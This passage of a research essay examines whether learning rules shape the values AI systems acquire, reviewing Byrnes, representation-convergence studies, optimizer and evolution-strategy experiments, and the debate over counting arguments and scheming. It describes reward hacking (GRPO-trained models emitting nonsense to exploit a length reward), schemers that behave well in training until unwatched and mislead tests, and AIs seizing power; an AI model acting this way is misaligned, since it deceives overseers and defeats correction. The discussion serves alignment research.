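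A persona vector is very different from a reward circuit. It describes a disposition the model already has and doesn't restore that disposition if it changes. It also lies in the same activity that carries the model's knowledge, so steering the model strongly along it can damage unrelated abilities. And because the weights are shared, training on a narrow task can change several traits at once, as appears to happen in emergent misalignment.

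### Copying people without wanting to

Byrnes's main argument about AI is that language models and people differ in how they come to act like those they observe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A person listening to someone speak also learns to predict what comes next, but predicting a sound does not by itself make the listener say it.

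Byrnes holds that people copy one another because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, someone is more likely to try skateboarding after seeing a person she admires take it up, and less likely if she despises that person.

Byrnes also asks the reader to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn what Ahmed wants, how long he waits and that nobody minds him standing there. She would join the queue only if she wanted ice cream herself. Most people would also feel some urge to do what others are doing, or some pity if Ahmed looked sad. Byrnes thinks these reactions depend on inborn social drives but come so automatically that people mistake them for a natural result of understanding others.

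This would explain why language models usually seem kind. When people are kind in writing, they are seldom carrying out the first step of a ruthless plan, and pretraining copies the way they go on as well as the way they begin. Byrnes guesses that 99% of the explanation for a current model's competent behaviour is that people would produce something similar. He illustrates this with invented chances of proving a difficult theorem:

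| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the two later stages together multiply it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining contributes about 95% of the improvement, a little less than Byrnes's 99%. The choice of scale also matters, because for someone who needs the proof, going from 1% to 30% matters far more than going from almost nothing to 0.1%.

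Byrnes thinks the later training stages also affect how much we can trust the model's kindness. Raters prefer kind answers, but they can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end once the model could gain from betrayal, so training on ratings rewards both equally. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards success however the model achieves it, and he suspects that this favours ruthlessness. He expects the problem to grow as more of models' abilities come from such training.

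He expects developers to create "brain-like" AI systems, which nobody has built yet, that learn a world model, plan with it and get all their aims from reward, without imitation. He argues that unless engineers gave such a system social drives, it would treat people like any other complicated mechanism and be kind only as a tactic. He thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of writing a reward function that produces real kindness, and it is one of his main research interests.

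This argument does not depend on the learning rule. The language model and the brain-like system could both use backpropagation and would still differ in their objective, data and source of reward. If Byrnes is right, these differences could change an AI's values drastically even if brains turned out to use backpropagation too.

### Replies to Byrnes

Shard theory suggests one reply, that an AI regularly rewarded for cooperating might come to value cooperation for its own sake, as the baby came to value juice. Byrnes denies that an agent that benefits from cooperation in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%.

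An agent that acts on reinforced habits may not treat the 5% of situations differently, but one that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward has a strong reason to, if it can recognise them. Byrnes is writing about agents that plan in this way, and Turner's argument about reward doesn't cover them. Byrnes also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and, he says, accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. That would suggest that rewarding good conduct isn't enough without the right social drives, though psychopaths may differ from other people in more than those drives.

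Others doubt that AI will take the form Byrnes expects. Asterisk notes that many AI researchers think large language models may not need continual learning or a separate world model to become generally intelligent. If these researchers are right, Byrnes's conclusion about brain-like systems may never apply. Byrnes answers that language models would then need far more selection for success, which would dilute what they learned from human text.

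A third, intermediate option is to start from a pretrained model, which already has concepts such as kindness and promises, and add a lasting source of reward that refers to them. Developers would avoid evolution's difficulty of rewarding concepts that the brain hasn't formed yet. But the reward would depend on the system's own idea of kindness, and a capable planner might find ways to match that idea while causing harm.

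Byrnes's strongest claim also depends on further conditions. An agent with no inborn concern for people has no particular wish to hurt them either. It would be ruthless only if people were often useful to its plans or in the way of them, and if it could get away with treating them ruthlessly. Both conditions seem likely for a powerful system with large aims, and much less likely for a weak one under close supervision.

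### Correction and capture

A lasting source of reward could make human values more robust by correcting them when they drift. Someone who gives up his friends for work will feel lonely, and the feeling will keep returning even if he argues well that he doesn't need company. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek others. The need for company may therefore work somewhat like the need for salt. A language model has no similar recurring signal to correct it when it drifts away from its training.

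But such circuits regulate a need, and meeting it may require a preference to change. The rats' dislike of the salt lever vanished overnight, while their regulation of sodium stayed constant. In people, the need for company can support kindness, but it can also lead someone to go along with a cruel group. The participants in Milgram's experiments may have felt both effects, if inborn social circuits made the learner's cries and open conflict with the experimenter distressing.

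Something other than the need these circuits evolved to serve can also come to control them. In the salt experiment, two injections were enough to turn disgust into craving. Robinson and Berridge apply this result to addiction. If a change in brain state can make a cue for a disgusting taste attractive, they reason, a drug that acts on the same circuits could make cues for pleasant things almost irresistible. People might even crave a drug that they know they will not enjoy.

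Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, whether or not anything good has happened. A minority begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including some who had never done so before. Those who gamble generally still know the odds and what their losses are doing to their families. Many of these patients' values are probably intact too, but the altered dopamine signal now outweighs both their knowledge and their values. The steering subsystem can't easily correct this, because its corrections have to pass through the receptors the drug acts on.

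When doctors reduce the dose, the compulsion often fades, much as the rats' craving did once their sodium returned to normal. A language model in use has no active reward signal that a drug or a user could alter. But anyone able to retrain the model can change its dispositions directly, and when that training stops, there is no older drive outside the weights to restore the previous dispositions.

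## Does the learning rule matter once data and objective are fixed?

Unlike Byrnes's argument, premise 2 depends on the learning rule. It claims that two learners with the same data and objective can still end up different because their learning rules differ. A network with only two weights shows how this could happen.

The network multiplies its first input by a, multiplies its second input by b, and adds the results. It has one training example, the input (2, 1) with the correct answer 5, so it has to satisfy

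2a + b = 5

The weights a and b both start at zero. The error is E = ½(2a + b − 5)². Its gradient for a is always twice its gradient for b, because a's input is twice as large as b's. Gradient descent moves each weight in small steps against its gradient, so a moves twice as far as b and the weights stop at (2, 1). A rule that moves both weights by equal steps stops at (5/3, 5/3). A rule that changes only the weight with the most influence on the error stops at (2.5, 0).

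| Rule | a | b | a² + b² | Larger weight | a + b | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal steps in both weights | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Most influential weight only | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three rules fit the training example perfectly but give different outputs for (0, 1), which was not in the training data. Each rule has an inductive bias toward the solution that is smallest by its own measure. Gradient descent minimizes the sum of the squared weights, taking equal steps minimizes the larger of the two weights, and changing only one weight minimizes the total size of the weights.

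The rule stops mattering in the same network if the training data also include the input (0, 1) with the correct answer 1. Only a = 2 and b = 1 fit both examples, so every rule that fits the data ends with those weights. The starting point can also matter more than the rule. If the weights start at (0, 5), the network already gets the first example right, so with that example alone no rule changes the weights, and all three networks answer 5 to (0, 1).

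A sceptic can add that gradient descent isn't the only way to reach this solution. If someone draws pairs of weights at random from a bell curve around zero and keeps those that fit the first example, the average of the pairs is also (2, 1). Individual pairs vary, though, and their outputs for (0, 1) typically differ from 1 by about 0.9. The dispute over premise 2 is largely about how much solutions that fit the same data can still differ in this way when networks have billions of weights and are trained on enormous amounts of data.

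### Networks that come to resemble one another

Rich data may push any competent learner towards the same picture of the world, leaving the learning rule little influence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this convergence is happening. They compared networks' representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce. As vision models and language models grew larger, the distances between items in their representations became more similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal reality.

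Comparisons between networks with different designs, data and objectives rarely vary the learning rule, because developers train practically all of these networks with backpropagation. So even if the networks come to resemble one another, that may not mean that changing only the rule would matter even less.

Later tests have also narrowed the finding. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They showed that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Wider layers give activity more dimensions in which to match by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match (576 for two networks with 24 layers each).

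To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the similarity many times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, an observed score s becomes

s′ = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score of 0.6 therefore counts as only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based only on whether networks agree about each item's nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85.

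Networks therefore seem to be converging on which things they represent as most alike, but not on how far apart they place things. Two models might both place white lies next to flattery, while one places white lies fairly close to fraud and the other places them far from it. If training made both models averse to fraud, the aversion might spread to white lies only in the first.

Models with similar representations may also behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. The similarity did not extend to the computation that turns input into action, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Much of it may come from shared architecture, because untrained networks had higher similarity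 scores (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Gröger and colleagues found that this type of measure gives inflated scores, so the exact values mean little.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the hypothesis is correct. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers who rely on the hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and that a better version would examine how a network uses its representations in a task. The overlap Raugel and colleagues found between brains and artificial networks also gives sceptics some support.

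### A brain-like rule compared with backpropagation

To isolate the effect of the learning rule, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) did this in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, using small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. They trained the networks on tasks that monkeys had performed while their neurons were recorded, including reaching for targets and making decisions about what they saw. They then compared the networks' activity with the recordings.

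Some networks learned by backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as another layer. Others used e-prop, a rule that leaves out the part of the gradient a synapse could not know. A connection affects later errors directly, through the neuron it feeds, and indirectly, through that neuron's effects on other neurons. Calculating the indirect effects requires knowing other weights all over the network, so e-prop ignores them. The change in the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

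Δwᵢⱼ = −η · Σₜ Iᵢ(t) · eᵢⱼ(t)

Here eᵢⱼ is the temporary mark from the three-factor rule, and Iᵢ, like Mᵢ, tells neuron i how its own activity affects the error.

Liu and colleagues measured how far a network's activity remained from the monkeys' after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. A perfect match would be zero. They also varied the size of the starting weights, as a multiple of the usual size. For the reaching task, at about equal accuracy, the average distances were:

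| Size of starting weights | Before training | After backpropagation | After e-prop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.423 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.407 |
| 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.428 | 0.432 |

The distances for the two rules never differ by more than 0.014, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Changing the starting weights moves the distance by up to 0.063, so the starting weights can matter more than the learning rule, as with the two-weight network that started at (0, 5). Liu and colleagues report that architecture can also matter more than the choice between these rules.

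This is the sceptics' most direct evidence, but it covers a narrow range of rules. E-prop is designed to approximate the gradient, so the result may show only that such an approximation produces networks similar to those trained with the exact gradient. Two cruder approximations, evolution strategies and another method based on random changes, produced networks that matched the recordings less closely at the same accuracy. The main comparison also used only four runs per condition, too few to rule out small differences. In a third set of recordings, the gap between backpropagation and e-prop was wider (distances of 0.395 and 0.442), though results also varied more from run to run.

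Liu and colleagues caution that backpropagation and e-prop may still work differently. E-prop usually takes longer to reach the same accuracy and does poorly on some tasks. Similar activity on a trained task doesn't show that two networks will generalize alike. That has to be tested separately. The comparison also can't identify the brain's rule, because several rules may produce similar activity.

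The brain may not even approximate gradient descent. *Curl Descent* (2025) points out that circuits that mix excitation with inhibition, or opposite kinds of plasticity, can change in ways that aren't gradient descent on any single objective. Such learning can still reduce an error. But if the brain learns this way, we can infer less about people from evidence that e-prop resembles backpropagation.

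### Rules that lead to different solutions

Engineers already use several rules that start from the same backpropagated gradient. An optimizer is the procedure that turns the gradient into a change in the weights, and many optimizers have the form

Δw = −η · P · ∂E/∂w

where P rescales the gradient and may mix its parts. Plain gradient descent leaves P out. AdamW, a popular optimizer, scales each weight's step separately. Shampoo also allows for the way a change in one weight alters the gradient of another.

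Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. They compared three optimizers over ten trials, and in each trial the networks started with identical weights. After all three tasks, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy because they had forgotten less, and they stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions of activity. In a second experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even when the researchers lowered the step size, whereas with Shampoo it kept some ability on earlier pairs.

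They attribute this to gradient descent adjusting each weight as if the others will stay fixed. When two weights could each correct an error, it changes both, overshoots and then has to reverse part of the change. Over time, this spreads a task across more of the network than the task needs. An optimizer that accounts for the overlap makes less unnecessary change to the weights, so later learning disturbs less of what the network has already learned.

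An optimizer can also favour solutions in which most weights are close to zero, for example by multiplying each weight's step by the weight's current size, so that small weights barely move. If both weights in the two-weight network start at 0.01, training with this rule ends at about (2.42, 0.16), which is close to the solution that uses only one weight. The trained network outputs 0.16 for the input (0, 1), whereas ordinary gradient descent from the same start would produce a network that outputs about 1.

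Pascanu and colleagues accept that engineers can often get the same effect by redesigning the network instead of the optimizer. This makes the distinction between a learning rule and an architecture less clear, and brains differ from AI systems in both. They also argue that every learning method favors some solutions over others, whether or not anyone intended it, so engineers might as well choose deliberately which solutions to favor. This is their reply to the objection that a learner should discover good solutions from data alone.

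Their experiments are small, and they describe them as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Both digit experiments also present tasks in sequence, which makes forgetting matter more than it would if all the data came together. Still, the results support premise 2 and suggest that "brain learning versus backpropagation" is a poor way to divide up learning rules. Two networks trained with backpropagation can reach different solutions, and a local rule such as e-prop may reach a solution closer to one of these than they are to each other.

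### Evolution strategies in language models

The closest thing to a matched test in language models compares evolution strategies with reinforcement learning that uses gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion of them. At each step, their method makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of random numbers εₙ to the weights of each copy. It scores the copies' answers and converts each score into Zₙ, which measures how far the copy is above or below the average. All the weights θ then change by

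Δθ = α · (1/30) · Σ Zₙ · εₙ

so the model moves towards the random changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. No gradient is calculated at any stage.

The main comparison was with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question from a single model, compares their rewards, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Both methods can use the same model, questions and reward, but their experience differs slightly because they get scores for different answers. Evolution strategies explore by changing the weights, while GRPO explores by varying the words of its answers.

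Most of the comparisons used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30 answers. Evolution strategies did better than GRPO on every model.

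Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result with the same evolution method and another implementation of GRPO. The two papers have two models in common:

| Model and study | Evolution strategies, accuracy on Countdown | GRPO, accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
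| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy on the Qwen model differs by more than 41 points between the papers, a wider gap than either paper found between GRPO and evolution strategies on any model. Some of the difference may come from measurement, since Abdi and colleagues report peak accuracy during training. Even so, a gap this large means neither paper can establish which rule learns better in general. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems. In all of their eight comparisons except Llama on Countdown, the two methods finished within about four points of each other, usually with GRPO slightly ahead.

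#### Exploiting the reward

Qiu and colleagues also found a difference in how the methods earn reward. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer briefly, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

This reward ignores whether the answer is correct. If the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three symbols earn the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, until a strong enough penalty was added for diverging from the original model's answers. Models trained with evolution strategies earned about as much reward without producing nonsense, even though they had no such penalty.

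Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour weights whose neighbours also earn high rewards. Suppose one set of weights earns 10 through a trick but its neighbours earn nothing, while another set and all its neighbours earn 8. Evolution strategies would favour the second. This would protect against tricks that fail when the weights change slightly, but not against tricks that survive such changes, as flattering the user might. The experiment used only two training questions, eight test questions and four runs for each setting.

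#### Forgetting earlier abilities

Abdi and colleagues tested whether training on one task damaged a model's other abilities. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy nearly reached its peak after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

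After 500 steps, the total change in the weights was also about 1,000 times larger with evolution strategies than with GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their starting values, while evolution strategies moved most of them.

The update formula helps explain this. Most weights have little effect on Countdown, so the scores give almost no information about which way to move them, and the average of 30 random numbers pushes them in an arbitrary direction. At this experiment's step size of 0.0005, chance alone moves a weight by roughly 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, per step. After 500 random steps, a typical weight would be about 0.002 from where it began, some 2,000 times the threshold for counting as changed. This random movement continues after the model has mastered the task, because the formula uses relative scores and some copies nearly always do better than others.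 Qiu and colleagues likewise found that in most models the weight changes looked almost like a random walk.

The two-weight network shows why this could cause forgetting. Once its weights reach (2, 1), random changes can move them along the line of solutions to (1, 3). The network's output for the training example is still 5, but its output for the input (0, 1) has gone from 1 to 3, and the reward does nothing to reverse that change.

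The lack of gradients may not be what caused the forgetting. The comparison did not match the size of the changes, so smaller steps or more copies might have reduced the forgetting. With 3,000 copies instead of 30, the random movement at each step would be ten times smaller. GRPO also had a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, while evolution strategies had none. Abdi and colleagues think this penalty may explain why GRPO's answers stayed close to the original model's. The forgetting test covered only one model and one earlier ability. In the brevity experiment, by contrast, evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did for a similar reward.

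Evolution strategies are not how brains learn either. They resemble a broadcast of dopamine in that every weight in a copy gets the same score, but a brain can't make 30 altered copies of itself, give them all the same questions and average the results. The experiments can therefore show that changing the learning rule matters in language models, but not what a brain-like rule would do there.

### From skills to values

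None of these experiments measured a value directly. HellaSwag and Countdown test skills, and the comparison with monkeys measures similarity of neural activity. The nonsense answers are the closest to evidence about values, because the GRPO-trained model presumably still encoded the fact that red is a colour but no longer gave a useful answer. As in the sales assistant example, that looks more like a failed value than a failed skill. But the training may also have damaged the model's knowledge, and eight simple questions can't show a lasting influence on choice.

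The evidence for convergence is also weaker for values than for knowledge. The maze-solving network represented the cheese's position, yet in many mazes it went to the corner instead. Two networks could therefore represent the world in almost the same way and pursue different goals. If *Convergence Without Understanding* is right that models are most alike before they reach a decision, they are least alike in the part of the process where values operate.

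The learning rule could more plausibly affect values through forgetting. A model learns honesty partly in earlier training, as it does the skills HellaSwag tests, so a rule that disturbs unrelated weights might make the model less honest while it learns arithmetic. Researchers could test this by training copies of one honest model on Countdown with each method, stopping when the copies had the same accuracy and their ordinary answers had drifted equally far from the original's. They would then put each copy in the sales assistant's position and see whether it still told customers about defects. A consistent difference between the methods would support premises 2 and 3.

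The sceptics could still be right about most everyday choices. Where training covers a situation well, as when the second example fixed the answer to (0, 1), different learning rules should lead to similar answers. The rule has more influence where the data leave several answers open, and arguments about which goals training favours start from these same cases. For a powerful AI, they include situations in which nobody could correct it. Developers can simulate such situations in training, but a capable model might notice that its power isn't real, and the data would then provide little evidence of how it would act with real power.

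## Arguments from inductive bias about which values an AI would acquire

The maze-solving network could earn its reward by heading for either the cheese or the corner, because the two were always close together in training. A language model that behaves helpfully throughout training could have an even wider range of values. It might care about its users, their approval, a high score, or something that people have no word for. The training data fit all of these, so which one the model acquires depends on inductive bias, and writers on AI risk disagree sharply about which values that bias favours.

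### The case for alien motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI trained by anything like current methods would have motives foreign to people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, complains that they never set out their premises cleanly. A fair reconstruction has three:

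1. Many different goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards.
2. Few of those goals are close to human ones.
3. Gradient training has no special pull towards those few.

If this argument is right, an AI will probably have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such an AI would kill everyone as a side effect of acting on those motives once it was more powerful than people.

The claim that many goals fit the same training behavior becomes stronger as systems become more capable. A system that knows it is in training, and has almost any long-term goal, has a reason to behave well until its developers stop watching. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, calls such a system a schemer. In his report on scheming, he noted that a schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal, while an honest model needs fairly specific ones. He puts more trust in a "hazy"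 version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something about training prevents it.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about that exception, because a learning method with a strong bias could reliably select a rare goal.

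### Counting functions and counting weights

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) try the same reasoning on a problem with a known outcome. A network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

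which has about 430 million digits. Only one of these functions adds correctly everywhere. Anyone who gave each function an equal chance would conclude that the network could not possibly learn addition, yet networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums. Counting functions also gets the effect of size wrong. Wider networks can express more bad functions, but they usually generalize better than narrow ones.

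Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did about as well as a coin toss on new data. Many had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right, so ordinary gradient training avoided bad solutions even though many were nearby.

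Belrose and Pope criticise the counting argument for relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the options are "kind" and "unkind", kindness gets 50%. If they are one kind goal and a thousand unkind ones, kindness gets about 0.1%, even though the AI is the same.

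Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied by defending a corrected version that counts settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose it takes n bits to write down all of a network's weights, and a particular function depends on only k of them. The remaining n − k bits can take any value, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings, or 2⁻ᵏ of the total, produce that function. A simple function therefore has far more settings that produce it than a complicated one does. Addition follows a short rule, whereas an arbitrary table of answers needs an enormous number of bits, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Real training doesn't draw weights at random, but the correction removes the absurd result.

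A bias toward simplicity also changes what the pessimists have to show. Suppose the goal that developers intend takes 20 bits to specify and 1,000 rival goals fit the training data equally well. If each rival takes 35 bits, the intended goal is about 33 times as likely as all the rivals together. If each takes 25 bits, the rivals together are about 31 times as likely as the intended goal. A long list of rival goals therefore proves little without some idea of how complicated they are, and neither side has measured that.

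One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that the shortest specification might describe a system with an arbitrary goal whose content comes from its random starting weights. Such a goal would almost certainly be bad, and a capable enough system would still behave well in training as a tactic. But the commenter accepts that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its lie. If training favours quick computations as well as short descriptions, that helps honesty, though nobody knows by how much.

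Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which are poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. The first argument is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The second holds up better, though ordinary skills also require sharp distinctions, such as between a sentence and the same sentence with "not" added.

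### Whether there is a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal in the sense the argument needs. They think gradient training is unlikely to produce the design some writers imagine, in which an engine pursues whatever goal is stored in a separate "goal slot" and an alien goal could be stored there without changing behaviour. They argue that an engine able to serve any goal has to carry a lot of knowledge that is useless for its present one. On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, much as in shard theory, and people describe these habits as a goal when that is convenient.

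Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but it would eat just as well if it aimed at small black dots, since most black dots in its pond are flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two the frog was after, and he attacked the theory of natural selection because selection could not determine which. Belrose and Pope reply that there need be no such fact, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

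This works for a frog in its pond. But a frog that snaps at black dots will go hungry in a laboratory where the dots are on a screen, whatever we say about its inner goal. The pessimists' worry still applies in the same form, since a powerful AI could meet situations that training never covered. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which habits gain influence in unfamiliar situations, and this is the question of how values generalize, put in terms of habits rather than goals.

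Their example of a hospital planning system is stronger. The system asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick a silly one that exploits the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a cunning plot to blackmail the hospital. We may therefore learn little from a component that looks like an objective about what the whole system will do when it searches harder. However, patients would still be denied their operations, and a scorer with a better understanding of the world might rate cleverer plans highly.

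Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, but their argument doesn't support so low a figure. They show that counting bad goals is poor evidence for scheming, which means only that the probability of scheming has to be estimated from other evidence.

### Alien motives and safe conduct

Carlsmith accepts that AIs may turn out alien in some respects, but he doesn't think disaster follows. He compares them to image classifiers, which don't see as people do. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. Yet the classifier handles most new pictures well. Alien motives imply strange behaviour somewhere, but they lead to catastrophe only if the AI grabs for power in the situations that matter.

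Carlsmith thinks the pessimists inherited an old picture in which developers build a single AI to rule the universe. Any small error in that AI's values could ruin everything, because it would push those values to extremes. But few of us would trust a human in that position either, and the evidence earlier in this report about how people behave under pressure gives no reason to. Developers mostly want a more modest system that follows instructions safely and lets people correct it. Carlsmith says he knows of no comparable argument that a slightly imperfect willingness to accept correction must fail completely.

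A planner that searches hard could still be dangerous. If it strongly prioritizes a result and a rule blocks the obvious route, it may find a neighbouring route that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could treat such rules as limits on its own acts. An honest person of this kind refuses to tell a lie even when it would prevent her from telling five later. Because she isn't trying to maximize honesty, she doesn't search for the most extreme way to be honest. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty might be just as safe to deal with. It is uncertain how well this would hold in a system that also pursues long-term aims, and Carlsmith considers the problem of neighbouring routes real.

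His reply also depends on reliable tests. Developers can learn how a model generalizes by training it and trying it in new situations, but a schemer would behave well to make the results misleading. He therefore thinks they have to rule out scheming by other means first. He would also avoid giving a system new powers just as its abilities jump. Even if we had come to know and trust a copy of a human brain running on a computer, it would be unwise to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day we put it in charge of something important.

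### Natural selection or childhood

Yudkowsky supports the claim about alien motives with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food rather than an overriding desire for descendants, so people now eat ice cream and use contraception. He argues that gradient training, which also selects by results, could likewise produce motives very different from what it selects for.

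Pope thinks the analogy with evolution compares gradient training to the wrong process. Natural selection changed genes, which built a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learned from experience. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, much as experience adjusts synapses.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
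| What changes | Genes | Synapses | Weights |
| Where the signal comes from | Survival and offspring | Inborn rewards and prediction errors | The developers' objective |
| Whether the learner has the concept it is meant to value | Ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness | Often not at first | Often, after pretraining |
| Who can correct a bad result | Nobody | Parents and others, in part | Developers, in part |

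Pope emphasizes the last two rows of the table. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. It also could not discourage a love of ice cream before ice cream existed. By the time developers begin to reward a language model, it has been trained on a great deal of text about kindness and honesty. Developers can also present it with the equivalent of ice cream and see how it responds.

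In an earlier essay, Belrose and Pope argued that developers should be able to shape an AI's values better than parents shape a child's. Parents have only crude tools, such as praise, punishment and example, yet most children grow up reasonably considerate, whereas developers can adjust every weight directly. Byrnes replied that this credits parents with a result of evolution. He finds it almost as odd to say that parents mould children into kind adults as to say that they mould them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He attributes most of the kindness to inborn social drives, which might take a few hundred lines of code to write if anyone knew what they were. Ratings of a model's answers capture adult preferences, such as a particular sense of humour, but don't supply the inborn drives from which those preferences grew.

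If Byrnes is right, Pope's conclusion doesn't follow even if his analogy is the better one, because an AI could learn much as a child does but from different rewards. Pope can answer that a language model doesn't have to develop its values from basic drives, since human text already contains fully formed ones. Byrnes finds much of this optimism plausible for systems trained like present language models, but he objects to extending it to the brain-like systems he expects.

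### What each side needs from the learning rule

None of these arguments requires backpropagation to produce stranger values than the brain's learning rule. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a process that selects for outward results and has no inherent bias towards human motives. Their analogy with evolution assumes that such a process need not use gradients, so switching to local plasticity would not address their concern. Pope's argument assumes that the two kinds of learning are similar enough for childhood to be a fair guide to AI training. Byrnes's argument depends mainly on a difference in rewards. Carlsmith's requires restraint to generalize well enough, whatever rule the system used to learn it.

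The rule matters more directly in a disagreement about hidden desires. Belrose and Pope argued that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, gradient descent would dismantle the plan and use the same circuitry for something that improved performance. Byrnes pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of unrelated thoughts, without the brain erasing it. He guesses that brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning. This is the model-free rule that could not explain the behaviour of the salt-starved rats, except that it adds the discounted value of the next situation, s′, to the reward that follows situation s:

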